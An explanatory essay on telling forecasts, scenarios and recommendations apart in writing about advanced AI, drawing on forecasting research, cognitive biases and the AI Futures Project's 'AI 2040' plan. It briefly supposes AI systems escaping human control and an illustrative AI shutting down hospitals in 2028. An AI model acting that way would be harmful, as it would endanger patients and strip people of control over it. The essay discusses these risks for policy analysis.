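# Scenario planning and forecasting in AI futures: telling a preferred path from a likely one

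## What forecasts, scenarios and plans each claim

A forecast states how likely an event or a value is, so that someone can later check it. A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go, and by itself it carries no probability. Governments, companies and research groups use both to think about the transition to advanced AI, often in the same document and alongside a plan they favour.

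Much of this writing is about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It also covers AI takeoff, the period of fast progress that some researchers expect once AI can do AI research without people. Some of those researchers want governments to slow this process down because they fear that people will lose control of such systems, or that a few people will use them to gain far too much power.

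Out of context, the sentence "the US and China agree to slow AI development in 2029" could be any of at least five claims, and different facts would count against each. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells the story of such a deal, and the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group also wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, about a president who faces this choice in 2028 or 2029.

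### One sentence, five claims

As a forecast, the sentence is too vague to check. "Agree" could mean a joint statement after a summit or a treaty with inspectors, and "slow" could mean almost anything. A checkable version would be "There is a 10% chance that by 31 December 2029 the two governments will sign an agreement that caps the computing power their companies may use to train AI." (The 10% is illustrative, as are the other figures about this deal.) Someone who said flatly that the deal would happen by then is wrong if 2030 arrives without it. Neither outcome would prove the 10% forecast wrong, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so judging that forecaster requires a record of many forecasts.

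An exploratory scenario describes what could happen. It might begin with the two countries reaching a deal, then describe what each company would do in the following year, who would cheat, and how the other side would notice. The absence of a deal in 2029 would not be an objection to the scenario, since it describes only a possible course of events. A valid objection would be that one of its steps is impossible or contradicts another. For example, the inspectors might rely on a device that nobody could build by 2029, or the Chinese government might accept in March the terms it rejected in January, without explanation.

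The author of a normative scenario starts from a goal, such as delaying superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, and works out how to reach it. In such a scenario, the 2029 deal is one step toward the goal. A critic can argue that the deal would not achieve the goal, perhaps because a secret project in a third country would build superintelligence anyway, or that nobody could complete the deal in time. Showing that the deal is politically improbable tells readers something important, but it doesn't contradict the author, who never claimed the deal was likely.

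Adding "should" to the sentence turns it into a recommendation. The recommendation may be bad because another policy would do more good at less cost, or because the deal serves values that the reader rejects. Governments often ignore good advice, so a refusal to sign would not make the recommendation bad. But a recommendation still depends on a forecast, because anyone who urges the deal must believe that it would improve matters, and that belief can be false.

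The sentence can also supply the condition in a conditional forecast: if the two countries sign by the end of 2029, there is a 70% chance that superintelligence does not arrive before 2035. In the notation of probability theory,

P(no superintelligence before 2035 | deal by end of 2029) = 0.7

where the bar means "given". The forecaster has committed to nothing about whether the countries will sign. If they do not, the forecast lapses and nobody learns how good it was. That is awkward for AI policy, where the proposals that matter most are often ones that no government has tried.

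Readers easily overlook the conditions attached to a forecast. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, used a computer model to work out where the world was heading if nothing changed profoundly. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo attribute much of the distrust of such work to people misreading what the results were for. Conditional forecasts are still the most useful kind for policymakers. A 20% chance of some event is little help to an official who doesn't know whether a given action would change it, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked it.

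### The Börjeson typology and backcasting

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, reviewed nine earlier typologies before proposing their own, which classifies futures studies by what the user wants to know. A study is predictive if the user asks what will happen, exploratory if the user asks what can happen, and normative if the user asks how to reach a specific target. Börjeson and colleagues split each category in two, and *Scenario methods*, an overview of scenario techniques, lists the resulting six types.

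| Category | Type | Question | Example with the 2029 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the likely development unfolds? | How likely are the two countries to sign by the end of 2029? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a particular event occurs? | If they sign, when will superintelligence arrive? |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen that the user does not control? | A European ministry imagines a world with the deal and one without it |
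| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if the user acts in a certain way? | The White House imagines how China might answer an offer |
| Normative | Preserving | How can the user reach the target by adjusting present arrangements? | The two governments stretch existing export controls and safety testing to slow development |
| Normative | Transforming | How can the user reach the target when present arrangements stand in the way? | The two rivals open their data centres to each other's inspectors |

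The type depends partly on who is asking, since the same deal is an external matter in Brussels and a strategic one in Washington. Börjeson and colleagues also allow that a single study can contain several types. A long report on AI may well explore three futures, forecast economic growth in each and recommend one of them.

Researchers disagree about whether predictions count as scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues include them because many practitioners do, but note that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) use the word both ways in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 computing papers that used scenario methods, 21 of them mainly about AI. They write that scenarios do not predict the future, and a paragraph later they list "predictive" as a kind of scenario. The narrower sense, which excludes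 predictions, seems safer for AI policy. If the word can also mean a prediction, readers cannot tell whether a scenario's author thinks it likely.

Backcasting is the characteristic method for normative scenarios. John B. Robinson coined the term in 1982 for a way to study energy policy, and credited Amory Lovins, who had worked backwards from desired energy systems during the 1970s. In Robinson's definition, which the Cynefin Co reproduces from a 1996 article by Dreborg, backcasting is concerned with "how desirable futures can be obtained", and explicitly not with which futures are likely. The analyst chooses an end point, works back towards the present and asks whether each stage is physically feasible and what policies it would require.

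Suppose the goal is that by 2035 nobody trains an AI system above an agreed level of ability without inspectors from both countries watching. The inspectors would need monitoring equipment in the large data centres by, say, 2033, to leave time for trials. Making and installing the equipment might take two years, and settling on a design another two. So the governments would need a deal by 2029.

That date was calculated by subtraction, without considering politics in Washington or Beijing, but it looks like a prediction in the finished story, which runs forwards from 2029 to 2035. The calculation can still show that a route won't work. If it had given 2022, which has already passed, the goal would be out of reach by that route.

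### Kahn, Wack and the oil scenarios

The word "scenario" entered planning through Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s at RAND, then closely tied to the US military. Kahn wrote accounts of possible futures as if people living in them had written them. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and applied the method to social and business questions. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archive of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, reports that two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined a 1967 exercise at the institute on the world up to 2000. The participants came away with essentially two worlds, one of free trade and harmony and one of protectionism and state control.

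Shell once planned with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explains that he came to distrust it because forecasts are right fairly often, since the world often stays as it was, and managers therefore rely on them until they fail. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was for US output to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

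Wack's alternative was to separate what past events have already settled from what is still open. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict flooding at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that. Wack called such outcomes "predetermined elements" and looked for them in the oil market. Demand for imported oil was climbing steeply, but his team found no producer that had both ample reserves and ample use for the income. Saudi Arabia, for example, had the reserves to meet the demand but could not usefully spend the money, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground.

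In September 1972, Shell's planners showed its top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation, and prices rose substantially. In the B family, enough energy became available. The planners wrote the B scenarios largely to show managers how much they had to believe in order to expect business as usual. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, assumed large finds in every oil province at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and years without a war, accident or boom that required spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of a large find. If there had been four provinces with independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would have been 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

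The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, well ahead of the date in the A family. Wack writes that by then the planners had stopped treating it as one possibility among several. They did not know how soon it would come, how high prices would go or how the various players would react, but they were sure that prices would rise rapidly during the 1970s. That last claim is a forecast, with a ten-year window and a probability near 100%, and it was correct. The planners were also broadly right about the mechanism, which was that producers would hold back output in a tight market.

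This is Wack's account, written a dozen years later, and *Ghost in a Shell* casts doubt on it. The history treats the story that Shell foresaw the price rise as part of a legend that consultants later built on. It also describes the planners as promoting a future that suited the company, in which Western multinationals regained their leading role. If that is right, the scenarios partly reflected what Shell wanted to happen, although they were officially about what could happen.

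Shell's 1972 scenarios did not change the company much at first. No more than a third of its critical decision centres acted on them, and Wack concluded that planners had to change how managers pictured the world, which a well-made document would not do alone. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction. That is a fair defence against the charge that the scenarios were failed forecasts, but it also makes the method hard to test. Most of the evidence that it works consists of anecdotes from Shell.

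### Tetlock's tournaments and the scoring of forecasts

A separate tradition developed around probability forecasts that could be scored. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts on politics and economics how likely various events were, then checked their answers against what happened. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers about 82,000 estimates from 284 people. On average the experts did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them.

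From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and others, won the tournament. It also identified a small group of volunteers, the "superforecasters", who stayed ahead of the rest from year to year. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so the results are weaker evidence about how well anyone can forecast AI in 2035.

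An entry in such a tournament is a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1 for an event that the organisers define precisely enough that nobody can later dispute whether it happened. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days in a city, and who answers "30%" every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

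The usual measure therefore also rewards people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecaster's probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier's original version, which the IARPA tournament used, adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2.)

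Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance to a US–China summit on AI, 30% to a joint statement on safety testing and 10% to a signed slowdown. Only the summit happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and their average is about 0.047, which is a good score. If the countries had also signed the slowdown, the last error would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would have scored by giving every event a 50% chance.

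The squaring has a purpose. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but writes down p, the score that the forecaster should expect on that question is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is the penalty for publishing a probability other than the one you believe, and it is zero only when p equals q. An advocate of the deal who privately thinks 10% but publishes 30% should expect a score of 0.13 instead of 0.09. This penalty deters people only if someone scores their forecasts. Hardly anyone can do that yet for advanced AI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks forecasts whose resolution dates have passed.

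Many AI forecasts are about when something will happen, so the forecaster has to spread probability over years. Suppose someone gives takeoff a 10% chance of starting in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030, 15% in 2031 or 2032, and 30% later or never. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the point with a 50% chance on either side, falls in 2030, when the running total passes one half. If this person wrote a scenario based on the mode, takeoff would start in 2028, even though they think there is a 70% chance that it will start later or never.

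A median is also only as clear as the event it describes. Rodriguez and Cox report that in July 2026 Kokotajlo put his median for takeoff at the end of 2028. By takeoff he means the full automation of AI research and development. Other writers use the word for the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, or for a sharp acceleration of economic growth, so their dates are not comparable with his. Wording can change a median greatly. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

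Sarma and colleagues want planners to spend less effort on exact probabilities. They observe that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they want governments to treat AI forecasts the same way, as material for building scenarios. This seems right for dangers but less suited to policies that the planner hopes for. Preparing for an attack is a reasonable precaution even if the attack never comes. But a government that relies on a future treaty for safety may have no other protection if the treaty is never agreed, so it needs some idea of how likely the treaty is before committing to that strategy.

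## Why a preferred future comes to seem likely

Someone who has spent a year designing a treaty between the US and China is badly placed to judge how likely it is. That person wants the treaty, has pictured it in detail and has planned the steps that lead to it. Psychologists have tested whether wanting, picturing and planning an outcome each make it seem more likely. The evidence is fairly good for picturing and planning. The results conflict for wanting, which most people would probably expect to matter most.

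### Wanting an outcome

People who support a candidate usually expect that candidate to win. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, warn against treating such figures as proof of wishful thinking, because some voters come to support whoever seems likely to win, and the same news can make a candidate seem both more appealing and more electable. An analyst may likewise reasonably favour a treaty partly because it looks achievable.

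To show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it, an experimenter has to control what participants want. Krizan and Windschitl searched for experiments that did this with outcomes the participants could not influence, and found 17 reports. Most of the experiments used games of chance. In one that Marks published in 1951, children drew from packs of cards and knew what share of each pack had pictures. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The difference was smaller among undergraduates who did a similar task in 1953. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

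These participants only had to say which card they expected. When experimenters asked for a probability instead, the effect largely disappeared. Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults who made simple predictions and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it would benefit the participants as when it would hurt them. In nine samples where participants gave probabilities or rated their confidence, the average difference was only 0.01 standard deviations.

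One explanation is that people who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for a probability, whatever they hope for. If they have to predict whether a particular card is marked, the odds favor neither answer, so hope can break the tie. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) later reported five experiments that supported a similar explanation, called biased guessing.

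Nobody knows the odds of a treaty the way card players know what is in the pack. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on more realistic events, such as contests between people, and the results were mixed. In two of them, people assigned arbitrarily to dart-throwing teams rated their own team's chances higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, with no overall bias towards the teammate. The five experiments with usable figures had a small average effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

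*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reports seven experiments and is the best-known failure to find the effect. In four of the experiments, people estimated the chance of drawing a particular colour from a grid or a jar of beads, and their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money. In two more, people read about rivals, such as firms bidding for a contract. They did not think a rival more likely to win when details made it more attractive, but they did think it slightly more likely when they were promised a prize if it won. In the last, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would gain from a large move did not think one more likely than did those who would gain from a small move, though a separate reward for accuracy may have hidden an effect.

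Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire affects which evidence people think of, but not how they judge a given body of evidence. A 1999 experiment by Klein, described by Krizan and Windschitl, also suggests this. Participants stood to win $15 if a particular person won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. Their hopes affected the probabilities they gave only if they had first heard the result of one round, which gave them some evidence to interpret. If Bar-Hillel and Budescu are right, the danger for a treaty's author is in gathering the evidence. An author who spends three months reading about arms control agreements that succeeded, and an afternoon on talks that collapsed, could weigh that evidence fairly and still overestimate the treaty's chances.

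Later work strengthened the case for a direct effect. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) had American football fans predict results through a season, and found that the fans were as over-optimistic after four months as after four weeks. Comparisons across preferences and fixtures showed that desire contributed to this optimism. Someone proposing a treaty gets far less feedback than a football fan. According to *Not by desire alone*, a later paper on the same bias, this work and a 2013 experiment that randomly assigned people's wishes eased the doubts that Krizan and Windschitl had raised. The bias persisted despite a reward of up to $50 for accuracy.

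Expert panels resemble forecasting in AI policy more closely than card games or football do. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the panel's. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six such studies. The experts gave higher probabilities to developments they found desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to those they found undesirable. The differences shrank over the rounds but did not necessarily vanish. Averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares, so a panel of people who want a slowdown could agree closely on a probability of a slowdown that is too high.

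But the Delphi experts already had their own wishes, so their forecasts have the same problem as the 1932 election figures. An expert may know of facts that make a development both attractive and likely. Together, these studies suggest that desire has little effect on a numerical estimate when people can work out the odds from the problem itself. Desire probably matters more when people must find and interpret the evidence themselves, as they must when forecasting a treaty.

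Krizan and Windschitl also point out that people have a reason to restrain wishful thinking when events will soon prove them right or wrong. Someone predicting a card learns the answer within seconds, and may also keep their hopes low to avoid disappointment. Psychologists have found that motivation has a stronger effect on judgments that people do not expect anyone to check, such as how convincing an unwelcome argument is. Forecasts about AI in 2040 can eventually be checked, but so far in the future that they may be more like these judgments, in which case the card experiments understate how much people's preferences affect such forecasts.

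The reviewed experiments left out outcomes that participants could control. A runner who badly wants to win may train harder, and so is more likely to win. Similarly, a US president who wants a treaty should give it a higher probability than one who doesn't. A researcher who wants the treaty just as badly should raise the probability much less, because they have much less influence over it. A sentence such as "we can agree this by 2029" obscures this difference, because "we" could mean the researchers, the US government or both governments.

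### Imagining it in detail

In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

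Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because it comes easily to mind. In both experiments, asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference. Because the study found no effect for the season's record, it should not be given much weight alone, but other researchers found similar results. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments, concludes that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. According to the review, this happens because they temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence, while neglecting the alternatives.

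A scenario writer has to do the same thing, often for months. Someone writing about the year after a US–China treaty, whether or not they want one, assumes on every page that the two countries signed it and looks for facts that make the signing believable.

Adding detail can also make a story seem more probable, even though each added detail can only lower its probability. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

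The longer story cannot be more likely, because every future in which both events happen is also a future in which relations are suspended. In symbols,

P(invasion and suspension) = P(invasion) × P(suspension | invasion) ≤ P(suspension)

Breaking this rule is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the suspension. People naturally ask how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded, and that probability is fairly high. This raises their estimate of the chance that both events will happen, even though the invasion itself is unlikely.

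Adding detail to an AI scenario can make it seem more likely. "The US and China sign a treaty in 2029" sounds doubtful to many readers. "An AI system shuts down hospitals in both countries in 2028, and the US and China sign a treaty in 2029" may sound more convincing because it supplies a motive. But the second scenario is less likely, since the countries could also sign a treaty without the hospital shutdowns.

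The Istanbul result is limited because each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave two contradictory answers. The estimates were also very low, and an error of a third of a percentage point might not change anyone's decision. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, also describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities.

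Tversky and Kahneman's data partly support this objection. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second group a higher figure, though it can't be larger than the first. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the share who made this error dropped to 25%. It fell to 11% when the students first had to say how many of the men were over 55. A treaty has no obvious equivalent of the 100 men, but a forecaster can imagine 100 futures and estimate how many contain a treaty, then how many contain one that an accident led to.

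Tetlock found a related problem when he asked experts to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, as part of the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*. Scenario consultants advise this kind of exercise because imagining more futures should make people less sure of any one. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a summary for Econlib (2006), reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, and that the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards.

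To see how this can happen, suppose an analyst gives a US–China treaty a 20% chance. Someone then asks about a treaty that follows an accident, one that follows a change of leadership in either country, and one that grows out of a trade deal. Each story is plausible on its own, and the analyst gives them 15%, 12% and 10%. If the three stories do not overlap, the total is 37%, although the analyst has learned nothing new about either government. Unless the analyst also lowers the chance of no treaty to 63%, the probabilities no longer add up. (The figures are illustrative.)

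Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who try to explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenario exercises affected them more. In a review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect was stronger for specialists than for non-specialists, and for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same. More detail also strengthened the effect. All of these conditions apply to an open-minded specialist who writes a detailed story about AI transforming the world.

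It is less clear whether the exercises also made forecasts less accurate. According to Caplan, the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and two countries are a small sample. Still, a set of probabilities that adds up to 158% is wrong whatever happens. The Good Judgment Project later gave some forecasters scenario training that encouraged them to imagine more futures and warned them about totals above 100%.

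Some authors leave out probabilities and present a scenario only as something that could happen. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists*, an article on the use of fictional scenarios in technology policy, argues that focusing on impact rather than likelihood avoids some errors but remains open to many biases. Leaving out the probability keeps an author from publishing one that is too high, but readers still have to decide how seriously to take the story, and vividness can influence them just as it influenced Tetlock's experts.

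### Planning for it

A plan is a scenario that somebody intends to carry out. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. They had also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible. Those estimates averaged 49 days, and only about half of the students finished within the time they had given.

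The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, despite knowing that similar tasks have usually overrun. To find out how it arises, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About three-quarters of their thoughts were about how the task ahead would go, and few were about earlier tasks. When people did remember finishing late, they tended to blame something unlikely to happen again, such as a computer fault. They did not underestimate how long other people would take.

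Asking planners to think about what could go wrong may not correct their optimism. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked people to describe a pessimistic course of events for one of their own tasks and then predict when they would finish. The pessimistic stories had little effect on the predictions.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the experiments on imagination. If picturing an event were enough to make it seem likely, people who pictured a late finish should have expected one. A possible explanation is that Carroll's students had no plan for the election, so they had little to weigh against the story they imagined. Someone with a plan already has a detailed account of success and may find a story of failure far-fetched. If that is right, a team can write a careful chapter on how its treaty might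 collapse and still expect the treaty on schedule.

*Backward planning*, a study of how people predict completion times, describes plan-based scenarios as simplified and idealised. People plan in order to succeed, so their plans contain the steps that lead to success and few of the things that could prevent it. The study looks at whether planning backwards from the goal could correct this. Backcasting already works backwards, but that may not help if the analyst asks only what has to happen for the policy to work. If the four years allowed for the inspectors' equipment in the earlier example assumed no disputes or faulty parts, 2029 is too late for the deal. The usual check is to ask how long comparable projects took.

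The planning experiments concern personal tasks such as finishing a thesis, and the errors are probably worse for treaties. A student mostly has to predict their own behaviour, whereas someone proposing a treaty is relying on people in Washington and Beijing who have their own plans, perhaps to build superintelligence first. A late thesis is usually still worth finishing, but a forecast that is wrong about a treaty's date may also be wrong about whether it happens at all, because during the delay a new president may abandon the talks or a company may build the system that the treaty's supporters wanted to prevent.

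### Who gains when a path looks inevitable

People can also call an outcome likely without believing it. In 1954, the psychologist Julian Rotter objected that the children in the early card experiments had no reason to separate what they expected from what they wanted, so their answers may have expressed only their wishes. Adults who write about AI often have reasons to blur the two.

A company raising money to build superintelligence benefits if investors believe that somebody will build it soon whatever governments do, because investors then only have to decide which company to back. Existing investors also gain from this belief, because it raises the value of their shares. Advocates of a treaty need politicians to think it can succeed, since few politicians want to spend years on one they expect to fail, and for the same reason opponents gain if the treaty looks hopeless.

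Optimistic claims about the future can change the outcome. If the Chinese government becomes convinced that the US will sign a treaty, it may prepare to sign as well, which makes the treaty more likely. An advocate could defend an optimistic statement on these grounds, but the statement is then an attempt to bring the treaty about. A reader who needs a forecast should ask how likely the treaty is, allowing for the small chance that the statement changes anything.

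Governments also write this way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the US, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they had different visions of what to do with it. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions reinforce themselves, because governments want a return on their investments and face pressure to keep their promises.

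Oldenburg and Papyshev find a similar habit among three rival camps in the AI debate. They compare one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harms AI already causes. They argue that all three treat the course of AI as settled in advance, which narrows the range of policies people consider.

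The argument seems too strong for at least two of the texts. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international halt or strict limits, and the Distributed AI Research Institute holds that people can reshape AI or reject it. Neither position makes sense if the outcome is fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats catastrophe as nearly certain only if development continues unchecked. Three texts are also too few to show how common the habit is.

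The people who pay for forecasts can add to the pressure. Andy Hines, who teaches futures studies, writes on the blog AndyHinesight that clients have often asked to have forecasts removed because they found them too negative, and that the events frequently happened anyway. This is one consultant's recollection, and such failures are easier to remember than the times clients were right. Public attention may also reward confidence. LeCompte notes that the more prominent Tetlock's experts were in the media, the more overconfident they tended to be. Journalists may seek out confident people, or fame may make people confident. In either case, the public would hear more certainty than the evidence supports.

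A feared future can also come to seem likely. Desire should work against this, and the Delphi experts did give lower probabilities to developments they disliked. But imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, whether it is good or bad. The forecasters in Istanbul were picturing an invasion, and Tetlock's experts were picturing the end of Canada. People can also benefit from making a feared future seem likely. A group that wants a slowdown gains support if disaster looks likely without one, and a company that wants fewer rules gains if defeat by China looks likely under strict rules.

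How strongly these effects apply to people who forecast AI is uncertain, because the experiments above tested students, sports fans and experts in other subjects. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others (2025) studied a related question in AI-risk debates: how people revise their beliefs when they work with opponents. Researchers could test the effect of scenarios quite simply by asking AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty, having half of them write a detailed story in which the countries sign one, and then asking everyone again.

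The problem is greatest in a document that describes both a hoped-for future and a feared one. Suppose a report contains one story in which the US and China race each other and lose control of superintelligence by 2035, and another in which they sign a treaty and keep control. Both are detailed, and a reader who finds both convincing may give each a 60% chance. But the two stories cannot both come true, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. The reader has also left no room for futures the report doesn't describe, such as one in which the countries never sign a treaty and superintelligence takes until 2050.

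## Sorting a document's recommendations from its predictions

A story about the future can be convincing in every detail even if its authors do not expect it to happen. To find out what they do expect, a reader can break the text into single claims and label each one as a recommendation, an assumption, an unconditional forecast or a conditional forecast. These labels cover nearly everything in writing about AI policy. An assumption is something the author takes as given for the sake of the story, without claiming that it is true. An unconditional forecast is something the author expects whether or not anyone follows the advice. Most conditional forecasts in these texts depend on someone following the advice.

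If the right label for a claim isn't obvious, a reader can try the claim after each of these phrases: "somebody should see to it that", "suppose that", "I expect that" and "if they take my advice, I expect that". The reader can then ask which version the author would defend against a critic.

A single sentence can contain both recommendations and predictions, so the sorting has to begin by splitting sentences into separate claims. A made-up example is "In 2029 the president offers China a deal, China accepts, and by December inspectors are working in both countries' data centres." The offer is a recommendation. The year is probably an assumption, since an author who wants the deal would be unlikely to object to having it sooner. China's acceptance is a forecast conditional on the offer, and the inspectors' arrival by December is a forecast conditional on the acceptance. It also helps to note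 who acts in each claim, because advice to Washington cannot determine what Beijing does.

### The story and principles of *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It makes a different kind of claim from the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, as executive director Daniel Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast. *AI 2027* was a forecast that followed the authors' best guess, at each point, about the most likely next step. *AI 2040* is deliberately optimistic about the government's choices and assumes that it does what the authors recommend. Because both scenarios go year by year and have similar titles, readers of *AI 2027* could easily mistake *AI 2040* for another forecast.

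*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the 90-page text chapter by chapter. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. In 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the president proposes that the US and China stop racing, and China agrees. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new AI training stops while engineers fit existing data centres with devices that would detect it. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

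Research restarts in 2030 under new rules. The economy grows by about 50% in 2032, most Americans eventually stop working, and the government supports them with a dividend funded by fees on chips and robots. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries pause again so researchers can learn to tell whether an AI system deserves trust. By 2040 the researchers have made enough progress for regulators to loosen the limits. People hand over so much to AI systems that they could no longer shut them all down, and careful progress toward superintelligence begins.

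The core recommendations are four principles that govern AI research from 2030, which Kokotajlo set out in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They include buying time, which means banning the process in which AI systems take over AI research and make it go faster and faster. Total research transparency means that companies publish how they train their systems and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private. Diffusing AI broadly means letting other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo expects this to happen naturally once progress is slower and the research is public.

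The principle of reversibility is there in case the deal collapses. By then the world would have far more chips than when the deal began, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 100 times as much computing power might make research about ten times as fast. A renewed race would be even more dangerous than the one the deal stopped. The countries therefore put their new data centres where the rival could destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia.

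### Labelling ten claims

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should take the main recommendations as advice and, by default, everything else as a prediction of what would happen if somebody followed that advice. He and his coauthors also wrote a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to make this distinction clearer. The table below follows his rule where it settles the classification.

| Claim in the story | Label | Reason |
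|---|---|---|
| AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US election | Unconditional forecast | The election comes before the deal |
| Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in about 2030 | Assumption | The authors disagree about the date |
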